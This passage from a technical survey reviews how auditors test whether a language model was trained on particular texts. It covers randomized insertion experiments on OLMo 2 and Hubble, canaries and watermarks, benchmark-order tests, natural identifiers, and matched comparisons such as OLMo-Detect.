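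Both figures depend on AI2's matching model, which an auditor of a commercial system would not have. The team therefore tried two weaker references. One was another AI2 model, trained on the same mid-training data in a different order. The other was the published checkpoint from just before mid-training, which had not been trained on any of that stage's data.

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs for 80% power |
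|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same order | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same data, different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Checkpoint before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None (average log-likelihood only) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – |

The choice of data matters a great deal, though their order hardly does. The checkpoint is a poor stand-in because subtracting its score does not remove the effect of what the model learned during mid-training, which differs from document to document. The figure of 14 pairs is optimistic for a real audit because it depends on the auditor being able to train a reference on exactly the developer's data apart from the suspect documents.

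The common scores were close to useless without a reference model. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527, compared with an average of 0.72 on WikiMIA's date split, and the loss adjusted for compressibility had 0.517. The best score took the log-probability of each actual token and subtracted the average log-probability under the model's predictions for that position. It reached 0.566 and caught 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, where guessing would catch 1%. These scores mostly rank texts by how predictable they are, and random assignment makes members and non-members equally predictable on average. The comparison with AI2's model shows that training did leave a trace on the documents, so a near-chance result from such a score is no evidence that a developer left a text out.

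### Spillover to documents outside the training data

The retrained model also gave the held-out documents higher probabilities than AI2's model did, by an average of 0.0243 nats per token, even though neither model had trained on them. The size of this spillover depended on the kind of document.

| Kind of document | Gain without training on it | Additional gain from training on it once |
|---|---|---|
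| arXiv papers | +0.0421 | +0.0232 |
| Wikipedia pages | +0.0107 | about +0.018 |
| Stack Exchange posts | +0.0066 | +0.0251 |

For arXiv papers, the spillover was nearly twice the effect of membership, probably because arXiv supplied 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens and training on some papers made others easier to predict. The amount of text does not explain everything, since edited Wikipedia pages supplied more tokens than ordinary ones but shifted less. The two models also ran on different numbers of processors with slightly different software, which may account for part of the shift. These differences do not undermine the comparison within pairs, because both partners come from the same source and share its average shift.

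It does undermine comparisons across sources. On average, a Stack Exchange post in the training data gained about 0.032 (0.0066 + 0.0251), less than the 0.0421 gained by an arXiv paper that was not in the training data. An auditor who applied the same threshold to both would flag the arXiv paper first.

Adding more documents does not fix such a comparison. Suppose an auditor suspects that a developer trained on certain arXiv papers, and compares their gains with those of Stack Exchange posts known to be non-members. Even if the developer used none of the papers, the expected difference is 0.0421 − 0.0066, or about 0.036. A larger sample reduces the random error around that difference but does not remove it, so the auditor only becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Banaei and colleagues ran this comparison with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted, and the test classified them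 as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

The auditor in this example would have correctly detected that the developer trained on arXiv papers. That might be enough for a complaint about the use of scientific papers in general. It doesn't help the person who wrote those 13 papers, who needs a comparison with other arXiv papers that the developer did not use.

Setting a separate threshold for each source makes single documents easier to detect. When all sources shared one threshold, arXiv's high-scoring non-members pushed it so high that few Stack Exchange posts exceeded it. Separate thresholds raised the overall detection rate from 3.8% to 16.5%, still at a 1% false positive rate. The rate was 52.0% for Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, and 5.5% for full arXiv papers. Dividing each document's gain by an estimate of its token-to-token noise raised the overall rate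 to 31.4%. So some kinds of single document are detectable under unusually good conditions, with a nearly perfect reference and non-members from the same source.

The two halves of a pair must also be in the same format. In one group of pairs, the team inserted text from one paper's LaTeX source, the code used to typeset it, but held out text extracted from the partner's PDF. Scores from AI2's model, which had trained on neither, already separated the two with an AUC of 0.84. When the team scored both papers in the same format, the AUC fell to about chance level, 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF. The difference in format had confounded the measurement even though random assignment had worked as intended.

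### Repetition, forgetting and later training

The effect grew nearly in proportion to the number of copies. For arXiv papers it was 0.0232 nats per token with one copy, 0.0396 with two, 0.0802 with four, 0.1593 with eight and 0.7258 with thirty-two. At a 1% false positive rate, detection rose from about 6% of papers with one copy to 14%, 41% and 79% with two, four and eight. The higher rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, so one or two unusual non-members determine the threshold. Even so, a claim that a model was trained on an individual text is much easier to support if the text appears many times in the training data, as a widely copied article might, than if it appears once.

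The model partly forgot the inserted documents, but results from the end of mid-training don't reveal this, because documents inserted early had almost the same effect by then as documents inserted late. Checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates show that the effect jumped when a document was inserted and then decayed. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates had a peak effect of 0.0843, of which 21% remained at the end. Documents inserted after update 20,000 had a peak effect of only 0.0217, but 82% of it remained, so both groups ended at about 0.018. The early peaks were higher because the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, fell steadily to zero over mid-training. That decline happened to offset the forgetting, but a different schedule might not. The true peaks were probably higher than the measured ones, since the first checkpoint after an insertion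 came about 500 updates later on average.

Developers usually train a model further before release so that it follows instructions. Banaei and colleagues put both models through AI2's full recipe for this, which consists of fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and two rounds of reinforcement learning. At the stage matching AI2's released chat model, 89% of the average effect remained, and the AUC had fallen from 0.767 to 0.697. But the documents with the strongest traces had changed, and the correlation between a pair's difference before and after this training was only 0.32. A developer therefore cannot count on such training to hide that it used a collection, though the training makes the evidence about any particular document less stable.

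### How far the OLMo 2 results reach

The experiment covers one small model and only the last 50 billion tokens of its training. Repeating the 4 trillion tokens before that would have cost too much. The effect of a document seen early in that longer stage would have had far more time to fade, and larger models may behave differently.

Because the team inserted thousands of documents together, the experiment estimates the effect of adding a document along with many similar ones, rather than by itself. Joint insertion probably also made single documents harder to detect. The held-out partners' gains had a standard deviation of 0.0286, far more than the 0.0075 by which two AI2 models trained in different orders differed on unused text. Most of that extra variation would presumably disappear if only one document changed. However, every inserted document began at the start of a chunk, which makes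 detection easier than in ordinary training data, where documents can begin anywhere.

The team chose only the plain comparison with a reference model in advance. They added the separate thresholds, the correction for noise, the collection-level tests, the forgetting curves and the post-training results later. The effect of membership is beyond doubt, but the figure of 13 pairs comes from a later analysis of a single experiment, so an auditor should not treat it as a general rule.

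### The Hubble models

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, also inserted texts at random, but they trained their models from scratch and varied the number of copies much more. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each comes in a standard version and a version with inserted texts, which include book passages, invented biographies and benchmark questions. The team randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times, so the texts with no copies are comparable non-members. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, loss alone gave these AUCs:

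| Copies in training | Book passages | Biographies | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first row agrees well with the 0.519 that Banaei and colleagues found for documents inserted once and scored without a reference model. The lower rows show that the same score works almost perfectly on texts repeated dozens of times. With the same number of copies, the models trained on a corpus of 500 billion tokens generally memorised less than those trained on 100 billion.

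Wei and colleagues checked for interference between categories of inserted text by training three further models, each with only one category: copyright, privacy or benchmarks. Each behaved like the full model on its own category. This is consistent with the spillover between arXiv papers, because two papers have much more in common than a biography and an exam question do. Inserted questions did sometimes affect other questions from the same benchmark. On WinoGrande, models trained on some of the questions did worse on the remaining ones than models trained on none. Spillover can lower scores as well as raise them, so an auditor cannot assume that it always exaggerates the evidence of training.

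Timing also mattered more than it did in OLMo 2's mid-training. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. A model that received the texts only during the last quarter memorised more than one that received them throughout.

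## Which tests have a false positive rate that can be calculated?

Banaei and colleagues could calculate how often chance alone would produce a result like theirs because coin tosses decided which documents went into the training data. An author who suspects that a company trained on their published novel can't do the same, because nobody chose at random whether to include it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that membership inference can't give such an author convincing evidence, however much the methods improve. Some designs avoid this problem because someone made a random choice before the text reached the web.

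### Why membership inference cannot prove training on existing text

Zhang and colleagues consider a data owner who has to convince a judge. Their argument has three premises:

1. The owner must show that the test rarely accuses a developer who did not use the text. In other words, the test needs a low false positive rate, and the owner has to know what it is.
2. That rate describes how models behave when the developer leaves this text out. To estimate it, the owner needs a sample of such models, trained in the same way on the same data minus the text.
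3. Nobody outside the company can produce that sample. Outsiders know neither the data nor the training procedure, and retraining a large model costs too much.

Because owners lack models trained without their text, they usually run the test on other texts that they know the developer did not use, and count how many it flags. A distribution shift can make the resulting false positive rate wrong, as the earlier results on date splits show, but it can be wrong even without one. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain poem would by chance give it a loss of 0, while every other unused poem gets a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 flags none of the other poems, so the owner reports a false positive rate of zero, even though the rate for the first poem is 50%.

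Better comparison texts are only a partial solution. Articles from just after a training cutoff resemble articles from just before it, but comparing them does not test whether the model was trained on older articles. The comparison may also have little statistical power, because a company with a cutoff in April 2023 might have last copied a particular news site in 2022.

Another option is to compare a published text with drafts that the author kept private. But final versions tend to be more polished than drafts, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the novels from the training data but keeps Wikipedia, which mentions Harry Potter. A model trained on this data will still assign a higher probability to the published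 text than to a version about Leo Osborne, so the test will wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the novels.

A date split can make a test's real error rate several times the stated one, as Duan and colleagues found, and a judge can't correct for an error of unknown size. This supports the first premise, even though courts weigh plenty of evidence that has no known error rate. A rough test could still justify a smaller step, such as asking the developer to open its records, where a mistake does less harm.

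The third premise holds for outsiders testing closed models, but Banaei and colleagues' experiment on OLMo 2 shows that it doesn't hold for every model. A developer could run the same experiment on its own model, though few would do so voluntarily.

Zhang and colleagues note an exception to the second premise. If the owner chose the text at random from a set of alternatives, the false positive rate can be calculated from that choice, without training another model. The argument still holds for text published without any random element, which unfortunately includes nearly everything now in dispute.

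### Drawing a marker string at random

Suppose a news publisher generates 1,000 random strings of characters, draws one by lot and hides it in the code of its web pages, where a crawler will collect it but readers won't see it. Researchers call such a string a canary. When a new model comes out, the publisher computes the model's log-likelihood for all 1,000 strings and ranks them. The published string comes first, so

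p = 1/1000

If it had come third, the p-value would have been 3/1000.

This works because a developer who never collected the publisher's pages would have ended up with the same model whichever string the publisher drew. The model may well favour some strings over others for reasons nobody understands. But exactly one string has to come first, and the chance that the publisher happened to draw that one is 1 in 1,000. In general, if the owner draws one of N equally likely strings and flags the developer when it ranks k-th or better, then

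false positive rate ≤ k/N

The formula does not depend on the training data, the model's architecture or the difficulty of the text. It also solves the problem with the poem, because a string to which the model assigns an unusually high probability affects the result only if that string is the one drawn at random.

A larger set of alternatives allows a smaller p-value. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a random nine-digit number in each article, which gives a billion possibilities. An owner can't score them all but can score a random sample. Combining results from separately drawn markers also lowers the p-value. If two articles carry independently drawn markers and each marker ranks first out of 1,000, the probability of that happening by chance is one in a million.

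The calculation requires that the string be drawn uniformly at random and that the choice of string not affect the rest of the training data. The marker should therefore be meaningless, such as random characters hidden in a web page, because people write about meaningful things like Harry Potter elsewhere. Someone may still copy the whole page, including the marker, so a positive result shows that the developer trained on some copy of the page, perhaps from a different site.

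### Watermarks and copyright traps

A marker that appears once leaves almost no trace, so the owner has to repeat it. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes how to do this for a collection of documents. The owner draws a secret random seed, uses it to alter every document in the same way, and publishes the altered versions. Later, the owner draws many other seeds and computes the model's loss on the marks they would have produced. The p-value is the proportion of these marks that get a lower loss than the real mark.

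The simplest watermark adds the same random string to the end of each document. In experiments with small models, marking more documents made the string easier to detect, but going beyond about 200 helped little. Longer strings were also easier to detect, because the average loss over many characters varies less from one random string to the next. A larger training corpus made the string harder to detect in a model with 70 million parameters but made little difference in a model with 410 million.

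The other watermark replaces letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, which changes the tokens the model receives. When several owners used this method independently, their watermarks weakened one another because the model learned many of the altered spellings. Random-string watermarks did not weaken one another in this way.

Wei and colleagues studied how many copies of a marker are needed for detection in a large model, using strings already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The strings were hashes, seemingly random characters that a standard program computes from a file to identify it. They compared BLOOM's loss on each hash with its loss on freshly generated strings of the same length. Detection at the 5% level became reliable at about 90 occurrences, but it also depended heavily on length. One 128-character hash that occurred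 only 12 times had a loss 10 standard deviations from the average for random strings, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only above 100 occurrences. A newspaper with thousands of articles could easily include 90 copies, but a novelist with one book would have to put the marker on many separate pages, because repeating it within one document seems to help less. Two long hashes that occurred many times in the same document were only weakly detectable.

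Copyright traps, a closely related idea, are invented sequences inserted into documents. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) describes inserting them into 7,500 randomly picked books, between 1 and 1,000 times per book, during the training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens. Documents with traps made up less than 0.04% of the tokens, and the model still did slightly better than others of its size on English benchmarks, so traps at this level need not harm a model. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the original proposal does not rank the trap against alternatives or bound the false positive rate. An owner can fix this by drawing the trap at random from a list of equally suitable sequences and keeping the list for comparison.

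Repeated strings are also easy to remove, since many developers delete exact duplicates before training. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), the content owner instead inserts one reference trap and several slightly altered versions of it, then tests the model on the reference. A filter for exact copies would miss the altered versions.

### Marked benchmarks

People who write benchmarks can hide the random choice in the answers. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds questions that contain an unusual phrase, such as "Trust your intuition", and randomly picks one option, usually a wrong one, as the listed answer to every question with that phrase. A model that has trained on the benchmark tends to learn the link between the phrase and the option. Anyone can check for this link by asking the model the questions and noting which option it picks most often, so the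 test doesn't need token probabilities.

With one phrase and ten options, a clean model matches the drawn option 10% of the time by luck. Two of the five clean models in the experiment did exactly that. Using several phrases, each with its own draw, fixes the problem. For B phrases and K options, the chance that a clean model matches at least t of them is

P(at least t matches) = sum from i = t to B of C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i)

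where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. Cheng and colleagues used eight phrases with questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam. After one pass of fine-tuning on the marked benchmark, four of the models matched all eight and the fifth matched seven. The chance of seven or more matches from a clean model is 0.000073%. Before the fine-tuning, no model matched more than one.

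The false positive rate is exact, but the power depends on how the developer trains. Fine-tuning directly on a benchmark leaves a much stronger trace than a copy among trillions of other tokens. The marked questions also made up a tenth of the test set in this experiment. A developer who recognises the phrases can delete them. The method doesn't work for benchmarks that are already public.

The test in *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) needs only one copy in the training data, because it marks every sentence. A language model rewords each question several times, each time using a different secret key to favour a random subset of the vocabulary. The owner publishes one version at random, keeps the rest private, and later compares the tested model's loss on the public version with its average loss on the private ones. The researchers inserted four benchmarks into 6.7 billion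 tokens of further training for Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, with each benchmark making up less than 0.001% of the data. The test gave p-values below 0.001 for all four benchmarks, compared with 0.31 to 0.54 on a Pythia model that had not trained on them.

The public and private versions must come from the same process. Some tests compare a person's original text with a machine's rewording, but a bag-of-words classifier could tell those apart with an AUC above 0.8 on four of the five benchmarks Rastogi and colleagues checked. It did no better than chance at separating their own public and private versions. Their p-values come from a t-test, which is approximate. An owner who randomly chose the public version separately for each document could use an exact test instead, much like the sign-flipping in the OLMo 2 experiment. The main drawback is that the owner has to publish the machine's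 wording, which may be acceptable for exam questions but is unlikely to appeal to a novelist.

### Testing the order of the questions

Benchmark authors sometimes make a random choice without intending it as a marker. If they shuffled the questions before release, every order was equally likely, and the published order can serve as the drawn string. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) builds a test on this. A model that has trained on the published file should assign the questions a higher probability in that order than in others, because each question has helped it to predict the next. The test assumes that the questions are exchangeable, which means that reordering them makes no systematic difference to the probability assigned by a model that has not trained on the file.

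The auditor joins all the questions into one long text, computes its log-likelihood, then does the same for m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a higher log-likelihood than the published order) / (m + 1)

If 4 of 999 shuffles beat the published order, for example, p = 5/1000 = 0.005.

This version is exact, but a p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffles of the whole benchmark. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the questions into about 50 consecutive blocks and shuffle within each. For each block, they subtract the average log-likelihood of the shuffled versions from that of the original, then use a t-test to check whether the mean difference is above zero. This can give very small p-values with few shuffles, but the test is only approximately valid.

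To measure the test's power, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens, which included ten small test sets they had shuffled first.

| Copies in training | Test sets | p-value, whole-file shuffles | p-value, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.099 to 0.544 | 0.156 to 0.478 |
| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less |
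| 50 to 100 | PIQA and three parts of MMLU | 0.009 | too small for the computer to represent |

With 100 shuffles, 0.009 is about the lowest p-value the first version can produce. In another experiment, with 1 to 7 copies of each test set, the block version detected some test sets at 2 copies and became fairly reliable at around 4.

The team then tested LLaMA 2, Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 models on eight public benchmarks and found little evidence that the models had been trained on them. The clearest exception was Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy, with p = 0.001. This is only borderline evidence because the team ran about thirty tests.

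These audits also show that the test can give false positives when nobody knows how a benchmark's creators ordered its questions. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for GPT-2 or for a biomedical model, neither of which could have trained on the benchmark. Those files presumably had some natural order, such as related questions placed together, which makes the published sequence easier to predict than a shuffled one. The researchers dropped the 14 files and analysed the rest, but they accept that the result is no longer proof. They urge benchmark creators to shuffle future benchmarks before release and to say so publicly.

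A negative result means little, because the test misses many kinds of exposure. It cannot detect a single copy of the file, at least in a model of this size. It also cannot detect paraphrased questions, or questions that reached the training data separately through forum posts. Rastogi and colleagues add that the test works only if the developer's software fed large parts of the file to the model together, because the model cannot learn the order if it sees each question alone. A developer who wants to cheat can evade the test by shuffling the file. A positive result, however, is unusually specific. It points to training on the published file or a copy in the same order, since exposure to scattered questions would not explain it.

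### Using random strings that are already in the data

Most existing text has no planted marker, but some contains random strings for other reasons. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes, cryptocurrency addresses and similar codes as markers, developing the approach that Wei and colleagues had tried on BLOOM. For instance, a scientific paper may cite a software version by a 40-character hash. The auditor replaces the hash with a random string of the same format, leaves the surrounding sentences unchanged, and compares the model's scores for the two passages.

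Rossi and colleagues generated 127 replacements for each real identifier. If the developer did not train on the passage, the real identifier is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 128. A single identifier ranked first would give a p-value of 1/128, or about 0.008. They pooled 100 identifiers at a time, combined several membership scores into one, and tested whether the real identifiers' ranks were spread evenly.

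They applied this to three Pythia models and to OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. All 31 tests on collections the developers had used gave p-values of 0.0031 or less. The seven tests on unused collections gave p-values between 0.066 and 0.963, all above the team's threshold of 0.01. Seven tests are too few to confirm a 1% false positive rate by counting, so the assurance of that rate comes from how the replacements are generated.

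That assurance disappears if the replacements differ systematically from the originals. The test produced false positives when the team deliberately used the wrong mixture of upper and lower case. Some long codes are also not random, so the team removed strings such as those containing "0123456789". They then checked that a classifier that did not use the model could not distinguish the real identifiers from the replacements.

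Of these designs, only this one can test ordinary text already on the web, which partly weakens Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. However, the text must contain suitable codes, which are plentiful in software repositories and technical forums, but a novel or a newspaper archive may have none. The same hash can also appear in a code repository, a forum post and an error message, so a positive result shows only that the developer trained on something containing it. An owner should search the web for other copies before claiming that the developer trained on the suspect text.

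Rossi and colleagues suggest extending the idea to school mathematics problems by changing the numbers, so that Natalia sells clips to 46 friends instead of 48. After they fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 100 such problems, the test gave p = 0.0000016. But people don't choose the numbers in word problems at random. They may prefer 48 because it can be halved evenly twice, and a model could assign 48 a higher probability without having trained on the problem. The extension may detect training well, but its false positive rate can no longer be calculated.

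### Long passages reproduced word for word

When a model reproduces several sentences of a book exactly, most people conclude that the developer trained on it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test. The passage competes with every other continuation that would have been plausible after the same prompt, and wins. If there are U equally plausible continuations and the owner tries P prompts, then roughly

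false positive rate ≈ P/U

Suppose the passage is 50 tokens long and the writer had two equally good choices at each token. There are then 2⁵⁰ possible continuations, about a million billion, so an owner who tries a million prompts would have about one chance in a billion of getting the passage by luck. Ordinary prose usually offers more than two choices at many points, though fewer at others.

Nobody can count U exactly, and real continuations are not equally likely, so this is an argument about orders of magnitude. It fails when U is small. For example, a model can continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", or repeat a passage from its own prompt, without having been trained on that particular text. Researchers therefore look for long, unpredictable passages and use prompts that are short or have little to do with those passages. Zhang and colleagues report that extraction studies following these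 rules have found no false positives.

Exact reproduction is much stronger evidence against chance than it is evidence of the text's source. The model could have learned a popular article or a famous passage from any of its many copies and quotations. Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment showed that it might even have assembled the words from near-duplicates. The source matters if the owner alleges that the developer broke through a paywall or downloaded a pirated file. Putting a different random marker in each edition or on each site could help identify the source, since the model should then favour the marker from the copy its developer used.

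Plaintiffs in the early lawsuits relied mostly on reproduced text. Wei and colleagues call ChatGPT's ability to reproduce long parts of old articles a key piece of evidence in *The New York Times*'s 2023 case against Microsoft. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the usual approach in such suits, and also cite Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes image generators. They are more critical of the ChatGPT book summaries that a group of authors offered as evidence when suing OpenAI, because a model could write such summaries after training only on reviews and Wikipedia.

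Wei and colleagues also note that proving a model was trained on particular data does not by itself establish copyright infringement, and that watermarks would be unnecessary if developers disclosed their training data. A disclosed list of files can show which copy of a text a developer used, which a p-value or a reproduced paragraph usually cannot.

### What the parties must fix in advance

The formulas above assume that the owner made the random choice honestly and before the developer collected the data. An owner with access to the finished model could instead score 1,000 strings, take the one that ranks first and claim to have published it years ago. The p-value would still appear to be 1/1000. Trying many models or many scores also makes a false positive more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%.

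To prevent this, the owner should lodge a dated record with someone neutral before publishing. A hash of the record is enough, because it fixes the contents without revealing them. The record should state:

- how the owner generated the alternatives, and which one the draw selected;
- where the marked text will appear and in how many copies;
- which score the test will use, how many alternatives it will rank and what result will count as positive;
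- which models the owner plans to test, and how the p-value will allow for testing several.

Having the neutral party make the draw is even better. The alternatives should stay private, because a model also trained on them may no longer favour the published one. That would reduce the test's power but would not lead to a false accusation.

The developer can also interfere by filtering out the markers, shuffling the benchmark or withholding token probabilities. It can replace the model with a new version halfway through the audit, so both sides need to agree on a fixed copy. None of this raises the false positive rate, but it makes a negative result weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on the data.

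A developer can also attack the test. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) describes how an accused developer could search for unused records similar to the disputed ones and show that the test flags many of them too, to get the case dismissed. This defence is fair if the test really does confuse similar records, but manipulative if the developer searches until some flagged records turn up and reports only those. A ranking test with alternatives fixed in advance leaves much less room for this manipulation, because its p-value is already calculated from the number of alternatives that scored at least as well as the real marker.

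Planted data is harder to guard against, because anyone who can post on the web can plant it. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) added texts designed to mislead membership tests to Pythia's fine-tuning data. They counted a text as a member if the training data shared a run of seven tokens with it. Some planted texts shared no such run with a target text but still raised the model's score on it, making a non-member look like a member. Others shared a run with the target but left its score low. With both kinds in the data, the AUC of a test using a reference model fell from 0.647 to 0.089, meaning the test ranked non-members above members about nine times in ten.

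Pooling many texts did not help. Before the planting, dataset inference, which combines several scores over a whole collection, gave a p-value of 0.007 for members and 0.952 for non-members. Afterward, it gave 0.999 for members and less than 0.001 for non-members. Mangaokar and colleagues imagine a disgruntled author who plants such texts online to sue a developer that had deliberately excluded the author's novels. They tested planting only in fine-tuning, where a few planted texts have much more effect than they would among trillions of tokens.

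Random markers have a simpler version of the same weakness. Once a page is public, anyone who reads its code can copy the marker to other sites. An owner could do this deliberately to falsely implicate a developer that had respected a request to stay off the original site. The marker would still have been drawn at random and the p-value would be correct, but the result would no longer be evidence that the model was trained on the owner's pages, only that it was trained on the marker.

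## Can matching and weighting repair a comparison made after training?

An author who planted no random marker before publication can only compare the suspect texts with other texts and adjust for the differences afterwards. Suppose an auditor has 100 members and 100 non-members. Topic A accounts for 80 of the members and 20 of the non-members, and topic B for the rest. The model gives every text on topic A a score of 0.6 and every text on topic B a score of 0.4, whether or not it trained on that text. The average scores are

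members: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

non-members: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44

The gap is 0.12 and the AUC is 0.80, even though training had no effect. As *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) points out, AUC and error rates measure only how well a score separates two sets. They do not show whether the separation comes from memorisation or from a difference in how the sets were assembled.

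Within each topic, however, the gap is zero. The auditor can therefore use matched sampling, pairing members with non-members on the same topic. This gives 20 pairs for topic A and 20 for topic B, with an average difference of zero. But the auditor has to discard the other 60 members and 60 non-members, and the remaining members are half topic A, whereas the full set was 80% topic A. If training affects the two topics differently, the result for the matched members may not hold for the rest.

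### Choosing what to match

Epidemiologists match patients on confounders such as age. In an audit, the confounders include source, date, length, quality, vocabulary and, for exam questions, difficulty. Exact matching suits categories such as website or file format. For quantities, the auditor usually pairs each member with the nearest available non-member within a limit, such as 30 days for dates or 5% for length, and drops members that have no match.

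The auditor then checks balance by comparing the matched groups on every feature, including those not used for matching, because matching on one feature can leave others unbalanced or increase their imbalance. A common measure is the difference between the two groups' means divided by the standard deviation, and many epidemiologists want it below 0.1.

Matching on something that training changed, such as the tested model's own loss, will hide the effect of training, even though loss measures difficulty directly. Suppose training lowered a member's loss from 2.00 to 1.95. Matching on loss would pair it with a non-member at 1.95, which is an easier text, and the difference would vanish. Banaei and colleagues could safely match documents on predictability because they measured it before inserting any of them. An auditor with only the finished model needs another measure of difficulty, such as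 the loss of a different model that did not train on the suspect texts. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, likewise advise auditors not to use the tested model's losses or internal representations in any adjustment.

Partners can also be too similar. Cebere's team describes a collection of wildlife photographs containing runs of nearly identical frames of the same animal. A model trained on one frame but not the next will treat the two almost alike, so the comparison will show little effect even if the model memorised the first. Emails from the same thread, which quote one another, could cause the same problem in text.

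Matching only on known differences may not be enough. Eichler, Champeil and colleagues (2024) found it insufficient in *Nob-MIAs*, where they tried two ways of building matched sets from Project Gutenberg books. In the first, they picked members at random, measured how many of each member's n-grams also occurred in other members, and added non-members one at a time to reproduce that distribution. In the second, they trained several classifiers to tell members from non-members by their text, then kept only the books whose classification was least certain. With their methods, the AUC of the best of six membership tests was 14.3% lower than on randomly sampled sets, and most of the tests did little better than chance.

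The second method also has a weakness, because it keeps the books that confuse a particular group of classifiers. These books may be unusual, or a better classifier might still tell them apart.

### How OLMo-Detect matched its texts

The most thorough matched comparison so far is *OLMo-Detect*, an October 2026 benchmark built on the public training data of OLMo 2. It covers nine kinds of text across three stages: initial training, mid-training, and the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. For each kind, the researchers took non-members from the same source as the members, using either held-out data or documents that AI2 had left out.

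AI2 had left some of those documents out because they were worse. For instance, it kept Stack Exchange posts only if the question had at least three votes and the answer at least five. A random sample of the leftovers would therefore have differed from members in quality, so the researchers took non-members just below AI2's quality thresholds and members just above them. For web pages, the two groups then had average quality scores of 0.01809 and 0.01811.

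They also removed every candidate non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-grams with the training data. After this filter, the average overlap was 5.31%. They then used a search program to look for a set of members whose word frequencies, and dates where available, resembled those of the non-members. The program repeatedly swapped members in and out, sometimes accepting a worse set to avoid getting stuck. The two sets had to contain the same number of texts, and their total lengths could differ by at most 250 tokens out of about 217,000.

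The table gives AUCs averaged over four models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Stage | Kinds of text | Matched on, besides vocabulary and length | Average of 15 methods | Loss adjusted for compressibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Web pages, academic papers, mathematics pages, code | Quality (web pages, code); date (papers, mathematics pages) | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Mid-training | School mathematics problems, Stack Exchange | Quality and date (Stack Exchange) | 0.64 | 0.78 |
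| Post-training | Example answers, preference data, reinforcement-learning problems | – | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Loss adjusted for compressibility, one of the oldest and simplest scores, had the highest overall AUC of the 15 methods, at 0.68. The best of three further methods, which learned from labelled members and non-members, also reached 0.68.

Mid-training looks easiest to detect mainly because of the mathematics problems. The eight methods with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 averaged 0.86 on purpose-built mathematics datasets and 0.59 on everything else. Those methods scored only 0.57 on mathematical web pages and 0.61 on mathematics questions from Stack Exchange, so mathematics in general was not unusually detectable. On academic papers they scored 0.50. An auditor therefore can't apply a detection rate measured on exam questions to books or articles.

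The balance check was reassuring but not conclusive. A bag-of-words classifier had an AUC within 0.02 of 0.5 for every kind of text, but the search had already matched the sets on word frequencies, so this result mostly confirms that the search worked. The sets are also small. With about 150 texts on each side, as for web pages and code, the AUC has a standard error of at least 0.033, so the check could miss a modest difference. The 13-gram filter might also have introduced a difference between the sets, as Duan and colleagues' filter did, and matching on single words would not necessarily remove it.

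### What happens when the matching is removed

The researchers also made a deliberately mismatched version for seven of the nine kinds of text. They kept the non-members but drew the members at random, controlling only the number of texts and tokens. The results of each of the 14 methods they tested changed significantly on three to six of the seven.

The changes went in both directions. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of plain loss rose by 0.29, while that of loss adjusted for compressibility fell by 0.31, to well below 0.5. The largest change for any method was a rise of 0.42. A mismatch can therefore hide evidence of training as well as create false evidence of it, so an auditor can't treat an unmatched result as an upper limit on the true effect. Agreement or disagreement between two scores on unmatched sets is also weak evidence, because the same mismatch can move them in opposite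 directions.

Wang and colleagues did not need matching in *CheckMIABench* because the shuffled training order determined which texts were members. They split Pythia's training data at step 97,000 of 143,000, just over 95% of the way through the first pass, and OLMo 7B's at step 400,000.

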